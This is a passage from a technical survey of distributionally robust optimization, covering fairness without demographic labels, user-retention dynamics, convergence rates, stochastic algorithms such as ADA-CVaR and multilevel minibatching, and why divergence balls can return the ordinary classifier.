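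*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ for the same purpose, which is 16 for a 20 per cent group. The paper's divergence omits the factor of one half, so the radius needed in its convention is 4. The paper's radius is four times that because its proof bounds $|L-1|$ by $1/\alpha-1$ at every point, although $L$ can reach $1/\alpha$ only on a small part of the distribution. The pointwise bound fails for shares above one half, where $L=0$ violates it, but the smallest of several groups is never that large. The paper's dual formula effectively doubles the radius, because it multiplies the tail term by $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$, which belongs to the halved convention. With $\alpha=0.2$, this formula protects every group above about 3 per cent. The guarantee still holds, but the formula produces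 a more conservative model than $\alpha$ suggests.

### Users who leave when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a guarantee for unnamed groups because many services don't record their users' demographics, and because a poorly served group can shrink. In their model, $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ is the group's expected loss, and $\nu$ is a decreasing function that gives the fraction of users who stay. With $b_k$ new users in each round,

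$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k$$

In each round, the developer retrains the model on data from the current users. If a group has a high loss, more of its members leave, so it supplies less of the next training set and ERM gives it less weight.

This can happen even if the two groups start out equal. In one of their examples, every user in one group has the value $-1$ and every user in the other has the value 1. The model estimates a single number $\theta$, the loss is $(\theta-Z)^2$, and $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$. With equal groups ERM picks $\theta=0$, both groups have a loss of 1, and about 37 per cent of each stays. Suppose that by chance one group has $d$ more users than the other, out of $s$ in total. ERM then moves $\theta$ toward the larger group by $d/s$. To first order the larger group's loss falls by $2d/s$ and the smaller group's rises by the same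 amount. If equal numbers of new users arrive, the surplus in the next round is

$$d'\approx e^{-1}(d+2d)=\frac{3}{e}\,d\approx1.10\,d$$

The surplus grows by a tenth in each round, so an imbalance of 1 per cent grows to 10 per cent in about 23 rounds. At the only other fixed points, the model returns the mean of one group. If the objective is CVaR with $\alpha$ no larger than the smaller group's share, $\theta$ stays at 0, because any move would raise one group's loss above 1. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their users, and the surplus shrinks to $d/e$.

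For a general smooth model, the fair point is unstable under ERM if a small change in the group shares alters the groups' losses too much relative to how strongly users react to loss. With absolute loss, ERM estimates the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size, so no retention function can stabilize the fair point.

The stability result for DRO concerns a group whose current share and share of new users both exceed a floor $\alpha_{\min}$. It assumes that no group retains more than a fraction $\nu_{\max}$ of its users and that the total number of users is at most $\sum_k b_k/(1-\nu_{\max})$. The group's share then stays above the floor in the next round if its retention is at least

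$$1-\frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{\alpha_{\min}\sum_j b_j}$$

For example, suppose the floor is 20 per cent, a group supplies 30 per cent of new users, and the maximum retention is 90 per cent. The group then needs a retention of 85 per cent. The worst-case loss over the chi-square ball is an upper bound on the group's loss, so if that bound is low enough, the developer can conclude that the group's retention is high enough without knowing who is in the group. The result doesn't show that a model with such a low loss exists. Hashimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice, since it depends on the retention function and the numbers of new users.

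In one simulation, a linear classifier serves two clusters of users that start at the same size. Under ERM, accuracy for one cluster collapses after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stays at about 80 per cent.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the idea on people, with a system that suggests the next word as a user types. From 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, they made five mixtures in which 10 to 90 per cent of the tweets were in African-American English. They trained two simple word-pair models on each mixture, one with ERM and one with DRO, which gave ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers interpolated the 1,000 responses to simulate how the groups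 would grow or shrink.

In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. A group with retention $\nu$ and $b$ new users per round settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so a lasting rise from 0.70 to 0.85 would double its size. But nobody actually left a service, and the workers retyped other people's tweets in a dialect the experimenters had assigned them. The gain in satisfaction is direct evidence about the suggestions, whereas the effect on group size depends on the assumed dynamics. The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority. Workers' comments suggest this was because they valued the completion of slang more than that of common words, a difference the training loss doesn't measure.

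### Larger sets and slower rates

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance*, Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences that connects CVaR, the chi-square ball and the KL ball. For $k>1$,

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$$

The chi-square divergence is the case $k=2$, and the KL divergence is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. Write $k_*=k/(k-1)$. If the ball is just large enough to cover every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, their dual becomes

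$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\left(\frac{\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]}{\alpha}\right)^{1/k_*}\right\}$$

As $k$ grows, $k_*$ falls to 1 and the expression becomes CVaR. As $k$ approaches 1, $k_*$ grows without limit and the largest losses dominate. A smaller $k$ therefore protects against more extreme reweightings, but makes the objective depend more on rare losses that the training sample may not contain.

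For bounded losses and a fixed radius, the worst-case loss of the trained model exceeds the best achievable worst-case loss by an amount of order $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Duchi and Namkoong prove a lower bound of the same order, so no other way of using the sample has a better guarantee across all distributions. The exponent translates into sample size as follows, leaving out logarithms and constants:

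| $k$ | Rate | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

The lower bound comes from rare events. Suppose the loss is $M$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. At a fixed radius, the adversary can raise a small $p$ to roughly a constant times $p^{1/k_*}$. If $p$ is one in a million, the adversary at radius 1 can raise it to 0.14 per cent for $k=2$ and to 0.83 per cent for $k=1.5$, and the worst-case loss is then the same percentage of $M$. A sample of a million observations has a 37 per cent chance of missing the event altogether, in which case it contains no evidence of this loss.

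These are minimax rates, which describe the least favourable distribution. For a fixed distribution with a unique best model, enough finite moments and a smooth dual, the estimated parameters converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate for every $k>1$. A developer may well be in this easier case, but can't confirm it from a sample that lacks the rare events.

### Digits, crimes and dogs

The experiments mostly use the chi-square divergence. In the first, Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST training set with typed ones. They trained the last layer of a small neural network without telling it which digits were typed, and compared ERM with DRO at a radius of 50. The error rates on typed digits, in per cent, were:

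| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1 | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1 | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

The error on handwritten digits rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. A radius of 50 covers groups down to about 1 per cent of the data, and the largest relative gain is for the 10 per cent group, well above that minimum. With no typed digits in training, the overall gain is small and the error on the digit 6 rises from 35.63 to 38.39 per cent, as expected of a method that can only reweight the examples it has. Including a few typed digits helps much more than the robust objective does. Six for each digit, or 0.1 per cent, reduce ERM's error from 17.35 to 12.14 per cent.

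The task in the second experiment is to predict violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. Over 50 random splits, DRO had a much smaller maximum error than regression with the standard penalties on parameter size, and a similar or slightly higher median error. Here the aim was to reduce the largest errors, whichever communities they occur in, so the result supports the method without any assumption about groups.

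The third experiment uses photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images of each. With DRO, the correct breed was among the model's top five guesses for 17% of images of the hardest breed, up from 3%, and for 38% of images overall, up from 28%. Because the average also improved, Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO partly acted as ordinary regularization. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain on hard breeds came from giving more weight to the tail.

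### When the worst fraction is not a group

The main objection to tail losses as a fairness method is that the worst fraction need not be any real group. Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of users and every member has a loss of 2. In the majority, a quarter of the users have a loss of 4 and the rest have none. The majority's average loss is 1, so the minority is worse off. But the worst 20 per cent of all users belong entirely to the majority, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 4. This is a valid upper bound on the minority's loss, but training starts by reducing the majority's losses, and it may raise the minority's loss if that lowers the CVaR. The tail can also consist of examples with wrong labels.

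Hashimoto and colleagues identify this as the worst case for their method. They warn that its "implied minorities" may differ from groups known to suffer discrimination, and they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. They also relate the method to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. They cite a similar criticism of Rawls, that he is concerned with an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals.

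The usual reply is that this is unavoidable when the groups are unknown. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) argues that disadvantaged groups are hard to define in advance because disadvantages can come from combinations of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes already have 1,024 combinations, many of them with few examples. The paper uses the worst subpopulation to evaluate a finished model, and looks for the smallest share $\alpha^*$ above which every subpopulation has an acceptable loss. In the four-point example, a limit of 3.5 gives $\alpha^*=1/2$. The objection has less force against this use, because if the model passes, every real group above $\alpha^*$ also has an acceptable loss, and an artificial worst group can only cause a false alarm.

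Results on CivilComments show how much worst-group accuracy is lost by training without group labels. The dataset contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with 16 groups defined by the identity mentioned and the toxicity label. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that CVaR, which does not use group labels, had an accuracy of 0.230 on its worst group and 0.835 on average. A method that uses group labels reached 0.516 and 0.828. The reported differences imply that ERM reached about 0.02 and 0.89. CVaR therefore achieved about 40 per cent of the other method's worst-group gain over ERM, with nearly the same loss of average accuracy.

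Missing labels don't explain all of that shortfall. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model for a few epochs, then train a second model that gives extra weight to the examples the first one misclassified. Their method keeps the same selection throughout the second model's training, whereas CVaR keeps selecting new high-loss examples. It achieved substantially higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR on the datasets they tested, also without group labels on the training data. Averaged over four datasets, it closed 75 per cent of the gap between ERM and a method with full group labels.

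The improvement depends on the additional assumption that the early mistakes come mainly from the groups of interest. This is plausible for their datasets, where a misleading cue, such as water behind a bird, predicts the label for most examples and fails for the minority. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues also found that tuning their method and related ones required group labels on a small validation set. A simulation by Duchi and Namkoong suggests that a little group data can help a lot, even if it comes from a group other than the one of interest. They tuned $k$ and the radius on 100 observations from a moderately unusual group, and the model also did well on a far more extreme group that never appeared in training.

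## Stochastic algorithms for large datasets

ERM scales to large datasets because its objective is an average. The gradient on a minibatch of a few dozen or a few hundred randomly drawn training points is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can take a step without using the other points. But the exact worst weights in DRO depend on all the training losses.

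### Why the robust loss of a minibatch is too low

The obvious shortcut is to find the worst weights within each minibatch. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 and $\alpha=1/2$, the CVaR is 3.5. In a batch of two, the worst half is a single point, so the robust loss is the larger of the two:

| Pair | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger loss | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

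The average over the six pairs is $20/6\approx3.33$. If the same point can come up twice in a batch, the average falls to 3. With batches of one point, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so the average is the ERM loss, 2.

The dual form explains why the error is never upward. CVaR is the minimum over $\eta$ of an average, and the full dataset has a single $\eta$ for all its points, while $\eta$ can be chosen separately for each batch. Here $\eta=1$ is optimal for the full set, and using it for every pair would give the six values 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and 6, with the correct average of 3.5. For the pair (2, 5), changing to $\eta=2$ lowers the value from 6 to 5. Only one of its points can be in the worst half of the pair, although both are in the worst half of the data. The same argument applies to any f-divergence ball of fixed radius.

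The size of the bias depends heavily on how the losses are distributed. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the batch has 100 points. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias is 0.0045. If a tenth of the points have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the CVaR is 1, but many batches contain fewer than ten bad points, so the batch estimate is about 0.12 too low on average. Reducing the bias to 0.01 takes a batch of about 50 points in the first case and about 14,000 in the second. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that for losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, where $m$ is the batch size. The bias in the second example shrinks at this rate.

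### Sampling from the adversary's weights

One way to avoid the bias is to store the adversary's weights and improve them gradually. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, do this with a game in which both players take small steps. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Draw a training point $i$ with probability $q_i$, its current weight.
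2. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ with the loss of that point. The draw already favours heavy points, so the gradient needs no further weighting.
3. Estimate the list of all $n$ losses by $\ell_i/q_i$ in position $i$ and zero elsewhere.
4. Raise the weights in the direction of this estimate and project them back into the ball.

The estimate in the third step is crude but correct on average. With equal weights on the four losses, a quarter of draws pick the last point and give an estimate of $5/0.25=20$. If that point's weight were 0.01, one draw in a hundred would give an estimate of 500. For the chi-square ball, Namkoong and Duchi therefore keep every weight above a small floor.

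The projection changes all $n$ weights, which would normally take time proportional to $n$. Storing the weights in a balanced search tree with partial sums at its nodes reduces the time per update to order $\log n$. For convex losses and a ball of radius $\rho/n$, the number of iterations is of order $(R^2L^2+\rho)/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ is the size of the parameter set, $L$ bounds the gradients, and $\epsilon$ is the accepted excess over the lowest possible robust loss. SGD for ERM needs order $R^2L^2/\epsilon^2$ iterations, so robustness adds relatively few when $\rho$ is a small constant, as it is for a confidence interval.

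Guarding against a real shift requires a fixed radius $r$, so $\rho=rn$ grows with the dataset. Protecting every group that makes up 20 per cent of the data takes a radius of 2. With a million training points, $\rho$ is then two million, and the bound no longer shows an advantage over full-batch training. The paper's largest experiment uses 723,969 Reuters articles and $\rho=50$, which is a radius of about 0.00007, so it doesn't test such large radii. In that experiment the method quickly came within about 2 per cent of the optimum, but full-batch gradient descent eventually found a lower loss.

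### Gradient descent on the dual

The dual form is a plain average over training points if the algorithm treats $\lambda$ and $\eta$ as extra parameters. Minibatches of any size then give unbiased gradients, and there are no weights to store. For the chi-square ball, point $i$ contributes

$$\max\!\left(1+\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda},\,0\right)\nabla\ell_i$$

to the gradient for $\theta$. The trouble is the division by $\lambda$. A point whose loss is one unit above $\eta$ has a factor of 1.5 at $\lambda=2$ and 101 at $\lambda=0.01$. Namkoong and Duchi report that SGD on this objective failed in extensive simulations, even when they imposed a lower limit on $\lambda$ that shrank over time. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes the same instability and found in its experiments that $\lambda$ was likely to approach zero.

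As long as no weight reaches zero, the best $\lambda$ is $s/\sqrt{2r}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. A large ball therefore makes $\lambda$ small. A small ball doesn't prevent this, because $s$ also shrinks if training makes the losses nearly equal.

The usual remedy is to fix $\lambda$ and drop the limit on the divergence. The adversary then maximizes $\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\lambda D_f(Q\,\|\,P)$, and the developer chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$ instead of a radius. The radius that corresponds to a given $\lambda$ changes during training, which makes it harder to say which groups the model protects. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) shows how to solve the original constrained problem by solving penalized ones.

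The dual of CVaR contains no $\lambda$, but it divides by $\alpha$. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) points out that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points in a random minibatch contribute to the gradient, and that their gradients are $1/\alpha$ times as large as in ERM. With $\alpha=0.01$ and batches of 100, about 37 per cent of batches contain no tail point and leave $\theta$ unchanged. The problem worsens as $\alpha$ shrinks. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that methods which enlarge the sample to control this gradient noise come to require significantly more computation than minimizing the average loss.

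### Adaptive sampling for CVaR

Curi and colleagues attribute the noise to drawing points uniformly when the algorithm needs points from the tail. Their method, ADA-CVaR, resembles the game of Namkoong and Duchi. ADA-CVaR keeps a weight for each training point, draws a point from the distribution defined by the weights, takes an ordinary gradient step on that point, and multiplies its weight by a factor that grows with its loss. The draws are uniform at first and gradually shift toward the tail.

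The cap is the difficult part, since no point may have a probability above $1/(\alpha n)$. Curi and colleagues define the distribution as if the sampler first drew a set of $\alpha n$ points, with probability proportional to the product of their weights, and then picked one of them at random. This keeps every probability within the cap, and the algorithm only has to evaluate the point it picks. Computing the probabilities exactly is slow and numerically unstable, so they use an approximation.

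After $T$ steps, the excess CVaR on the training set is of order $\sqrt{n\log n/T}$, plus the error of a solver that nearly minimizes any weighted average of the losses. No one can guarantee such a solver for a neural network. In practice, the method reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 7 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed version of the dual. The ordinary dual method never exceeded 70 per cent.

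These figures measure accuracy, but the objective is the CVaR of a surrogate loss. In the tests with logistic regression and $\alpha=0.01$, the dual method achieved a lower CVaR than ADA-CVaR but had poor accuracy, because it learned to give every label nearly the same probability. A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50 per cent has a logistic loss of 0.69 on every point, so its CVaR is also 0.69. A more useful classifier that sometimes gives the right label a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3 on those points, so its CVaR can be higher. Part of ADA-CVaR's advantage in classification may therefore come from not minimizing the stated objective as far as the dual method does. Curi and colleagues suggest that the changing distributions during training help against shifts less extreme than the worst case.

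### Imitating a large batch with small ones

Levy and colleagues return to the simplest approach, finding the worst weights within a minibatch, and make the batch large enough that the bias doesn't matter. In the worst case, the batch needs about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ points. Gradients from such large batches have little noise, so about $1/\epsilon$ steps are enough with momentum and a smoothed objective.

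Their second method obtains the bias of a large batch at a fraction of its cost. The gradient for a large batch equals, on average, the gradient for a small one plus a correction for each doubling of the batch size. Multilevel Monte Carlo picks one doubling at random, computes its correction, and divides by the probability of having picked it. It picks the large, expensive doublings rarely. For CVaR the procedure is as follows, with $m_0$ chosen so that $\alpha m_0$ is a whole number:

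```
TAIL(S):
    compute the loss of the current model on every point in S
    keep the alpha * |S| points with the largest losses
    return the average gradient over these points

repeat until the step budget runs out:
    draw a level j from 1, ..., J with probability p[j],
        where p[j] = 2^(-j) for j < J and p[J] = 2^(-(J-1))
    draw a batch S of m0 * 2^j training points
    split S into halves A and B; let C be its first m0 points
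    g = TAIL(C) + (TAIL(S) - TAIL(A)/2 - TAIL(B)/2) / p[j]
    theta = theta - stepsize * g

return the average of theta over all steps
```

With $m_0=50$ and $J=5$, a step uses 300 points on average and has the same expected gradient as a batch of 1,600. The plain minibatch method draws only $C$ and sets $g$ to `TAIL(C)`.

The corrections shrink fast enough that dividing them by a small probability doesn't bring back the noise of the dual method. When two halves with $m$ points in total merge, only about $\sqrt{\alpha m}$ of the $\alpha m$ tail points change, so the correction is about $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$. Its square halves each time $m$ doubles, which cancels the growth of $1/p_j$ in the variance. If $m_0$ is about $1/\alpha$, each level adds a constant amount of variance, and the total number of gradient evaluations is of order $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$, up to logarithms. This rate is optimal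 for convex losses, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues mention in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021).

The worst-case counts for CVaR with convex losses are below. They omit constants and logarithms, and the last column takes $n=10^6$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $n/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Adaptive sampling | $n/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
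| Gradient descent on the dual | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | $10^{6}$ |
| Minibatch | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^3)$ | $10^{7}$ |
| Multilevel | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $10^{5}$ |

The dual method's count contains $\alpha^2$ because a poor value of $\eta$ can put every point in the tail, and each point's gradient is then $1/\alpha$ times too large. The minibatch and multilevel counts don't depend on the number of training points or parameters. Levy and colleagues also give the first guarantees of this kind for chi-square sets.

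The table is a poor guide to actual speed. Adaptive sampling has the same bound as full-batch training, yet Curi and colleagues found that it learned faster than ERM in their tests. The table suggests that the multilevel method is a hundred thousand times more efficient than full-batch training, but Levy and colleagues found their algorithms 9 to 36 times more efficient than full-batch methods in experiments on MNIST and ImageNet. That is still a large gain, though few people would use full-batch methods on a dataset of that size.

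### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, which make minimizing the robust loss intractable in general. Researchers instead prove that an algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient of the robust objective has length at most $\epsilon$. Such a point may have a high loss, so these guarantees describe the training process more than the quality of the model.

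For the penalized problem with a fixed $\lambda$, Jin and colleagues show that an algorithm can minimize over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, because a point that is nearly stationary in both is nearly stationary for the robust objective. Ordinary SGD theory still doesn't apply. In one example with the chi-square divergence, the loss grows like $x^2$ while the dual objective grows like $x^4$. The variance of the dual objective's gradient grows without limit, even though the noise in the original gradient vanishes.

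The solution uses the fact that the variance of the stochastic gradient can exceed a constant only in proportion to the squared length of the true gradient. The gradient is therefore large wherever the noise is large, and an algorithm can take steps of fixed length in the direction of a running average of past gradients. This method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations, the best possible exponent for smooth non-convex training without an adversary. However, the constant in the variance bound contains $1/\lambda^2$, so a small $\lambda$ still requires many gradient evaluations.

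CVaR has a kink at the threshold, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Jin and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version, for which plain SGD achieves the same $\epsilon^{-4}$ complexity. An earlier smoothing by Soma and Yoshida needed $\epsilon^{-6}$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the new bound on computation by 16, compared with 64 for the earlier one.

The KL divergence falls outside this theory because its conjugate is an exponential, whose curvature has no upper limit. With a fixed $\lambda$, the gradient of its robust objective is a ratio of two averages:

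$$\nabla\left[\lambda\log\!\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right)\right]=\frac{\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\,\nabla\ell_i}{\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}$$

A ratio of minibatch averages is biased. For the four losses and $\lambda=2$, the objective is 2.96 on the full set but averages 2.50 over the six possible minibatches of two. Qi, Guo and colleagues (2021) avoid large batches by treating the objective as a function of an average and tracking that average during training. The simplest version keeps a running average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ over many batches and uses it as the ratio's denominator. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to a KL ball with a fixed radius, with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the sample size.

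Recent papers mostly improve particular cases. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) concerns the logarithm of summed exponentials that appears in the KL objective. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats non-convex losses with a limit on the divergence instead of a fixed penalty. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also limits each training example's influence on the result, which seems hard to reconcile with an adversary that concentrates weight on a few examples.

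An algorithm that needs few steps can still be slow if each step is hard to compute. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves step counts of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ for convex losses and $\epsilon^{-4}$ for a class of non-convex ones. But its uncertainty set allows new data points, so each evaluation requires a global search over possible points for every data source, and these searches are generally non-convex.

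### Software and the remaining costs for deep networks

Levy and colleagues released their PyTorch code as `fast-dro`, and Curi and colleagues released theirs as `adacvar`. Both are research code and may not run with current versions of their dependencies. For a convex problem with a few thousand points, a general solver such as Gurobi can minimize the dual directly. Namkoong and Duchi used Gurobi as a baseline on a problem with 2,000 points and 500 features, and found that it was accurate but scaled poorly.

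For a deep network, the minibatch method adds only a few lines to an ordinary training loop, which sort the losses in the batch and average the largest. The main overhead is computing losses for points that the algorithm then discards. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so ERM takes about as long as 3 forward passes per example. At $\alpha=0.1$, each example that contributes a gradient requires ten forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to about 12 forward passes. At $\alpha=0.01$, the total is about 102.

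Adaptive sampling avoids most of this waste by recording which points were hard, but the record is useful only if training returns to the same points. Random alterations of the training images make the effective dataset infinite, so Curi and colleagues treated each original image and its altered copies as a single point. Pretraining for large language models often uses each document only once, in which case a record of that document's difficulty is no help. The multilevel method doesn't need such a record, but its batch size varies from step to step, by a factor of 16 in the example above, which is awkward on hardware that runs most efficiently with fixed batch sizes.

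## Why a divergence ball can return the ordinary classifier

An algorithm can find the exact minimum of the robust loss and still return a classifier that is no more robust than ERM's. One reason is that users care how often a classifier is wrong, but training minimizes a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with an f-divergence ball of fixed radius, this mismatch can make robust training return the same classifier as ERM. Large neural networks have a separate problem. They can fit every training point, which leaves no large losses for the adversary to upweight.

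### Worst-case error rises with ordinary error

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Take a classifier with error rate $e$. All its mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some more than others, and since $f$ is convex, equal weights use up the least divergence. The same goes for the correct predictions. The adversary therefore only has to choose two numbers, a weight $w_1$ for mistakes and a weight $w_0$ for the rest:

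$$\max\; e\,w_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,w_1+(1-e)\,w_0=1,\qquad e f(w_1)+(1-e)f(w_0)\le r$$

Nothing about the classifier enters this problem except $e$. Hu and colleagues prove that the maximum rises strictly with $e$ until it reaches 1, and then stays there. For the chi-square ball, the variance of the 0-1 loss is $e(1-e)$, and the worst-case error is

$$e+\sqrt{2r}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}\qquad\text{for } e\le\frac{1}{1+2r}$$

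At a radius of $r=0.125$, $\sqrt{2r}=0.5$, so an ordinary error of 10 per cent becomes a worst-case error of $0.10+0.5\times0.30=25$ per cent, and 12 per cent becomes about 28 per cent. For CVaR the worst-case error is $e/\alpha$, capped at 1. When the ball is large, classifiers with different ordinary errors can have the same worst-case error. At a radius of 2, which protects every group with a 20 per cent share, any classifier with an ordinary error of 20 per cent or more has a worst-case error of 100 per cent.

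The 25 per cent is still a valid upper bound on the first classifier's error under every distribution in the ball, but it gives no reason to choose a different classifier. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who tunes the regularization strength by worst-case error on held-out data will pick the setting with the lowest ordinary error, because the theorem also holds for samples.

### Surrogate losses and steeper losses

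Surrogate losses take many values, so this argument doesn't cover training. A second theorem does, under strong assumptions. It requires that the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function, that $f$ is differentiable, and that the loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing the expected loss also minimizes the error rate. It also requires some symmetry between the labels, which the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses have. Under these conditions, the robust classifier predicts the label that is most probable under the *training* distribution, at every input to which the worst-case distribution gives weight. With a KL ball, the worst-case distribution gives weight to every input, so the robust and ordinary classifiers agree everywhere. With other divergences, at least one robust solution agrees with the ordinary classifier everywhere.

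Suppose that an input has a 70 per cent chance of being a cat and a 30 per cent chance of being a dog, and that the robust classifier predicts dog. The classifier is optimal for the adversary's distribution, so the adversary must have made dog the more likely label by raising its weight relative to cat. But a classifier that predicts dog has a larger loss on cats, so moving a little weight back to cat would increase the average loss without increasing the divergence. The adversary therefore had not chosen the worst distribution.

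The adversary can still make the model less confident. With the logistic loss and a KL ball for which the Lagrange multiplier on the divergence constraint, $\lambda$, is 1, the robust model's odds for cat are the square root of the true odds, $\sqrt{7/3}\approx1.53$. It assigns cat a probability of 60 per cent instead of 70, and still predicts cat.

The third theorem drops the assumption of unlimited models. It covers any model with a single real-valued output $\hat y$, deep networks included, trained on a finite sample with a differentiable loss. At a stationary point of the robust problem, the adversary's weights never decrease as the loss increases, so they can be written as a function $h(\ell)$. Now define a new loss by its slope:

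$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{new}}}{\partial\hat y}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat y}$$

The robust solution is also a stationary point of ERM with this loss, which Hu and colleagues call steeper than the original. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the solution is the global minimum of both problems.

In the KL example, let $m$ be the margin, the model's output with its sign chosen so that $m$ is positive for a correct prediction. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and with $\lambda=1$ the adversary's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by this weight gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss. Robust training with the logistic loss is therefore ordinary training with the exponential loss. At a badly misclassified point with $m=-5$, the logistic loss is about twice as steep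 as at the decision boundary, while the exponential loss is 148 times as steep, which is dangerous if the point has the wrong label.

The steeper loss remains calibrated as long as the adversary gives some weight to points on the boundary. A KL ball always does, but CVaR and large chi-square balls may not, because they give no weight to points whose loss is below a threshold. If that threshold is above 0.69, the logistic loss on the boundary, the new loss is flat on both sides of the boundary and doesn't push nearby points to the correct side. This may partly explain why some CVaR models reach a low tail loss with poor accuracy.

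Hu and colleagues conclude that divergence DRO, like ERM, aims to fit the training distribution. The third theorem doesn't quite establish this for limited models, because the new loss differs from the old one, and a linear model that can't represent the best classifier may end up with a different boundary under each. But the theorem removes any general reason to expect the new boundary to make fewer errors on shifted data. In regression, where developers often train and test with the same loss, the steeper loss can make the model more robust, but also more sensitive to outliers.

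### Reweighting whole groups

All three proofs rely on the adversary's freedom to weight each point separately. Hu and colleagues therefore propose an uncertainty set in which the adversary can choose only one weight per group. The shares of the groups may change between training and use, but the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same. The developer has to supply the groups, which could be the class labels, finer categories within a class (such as types of flu), or where and when the data were collected, if cases from the same source are likely to become more or less common together.

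Suppose two groups make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data. Model A is wrong on 5 per cent of the large group and 55 per cent of the small one, and model B is wrong on 12 per cent of each.

| Weighting | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 10 | 12 |
| Worst case over single points, radius 0.125 | 25 | 28 |
| Worst case over groups, radius 0.125 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Equal group weights | 30 | 12 |

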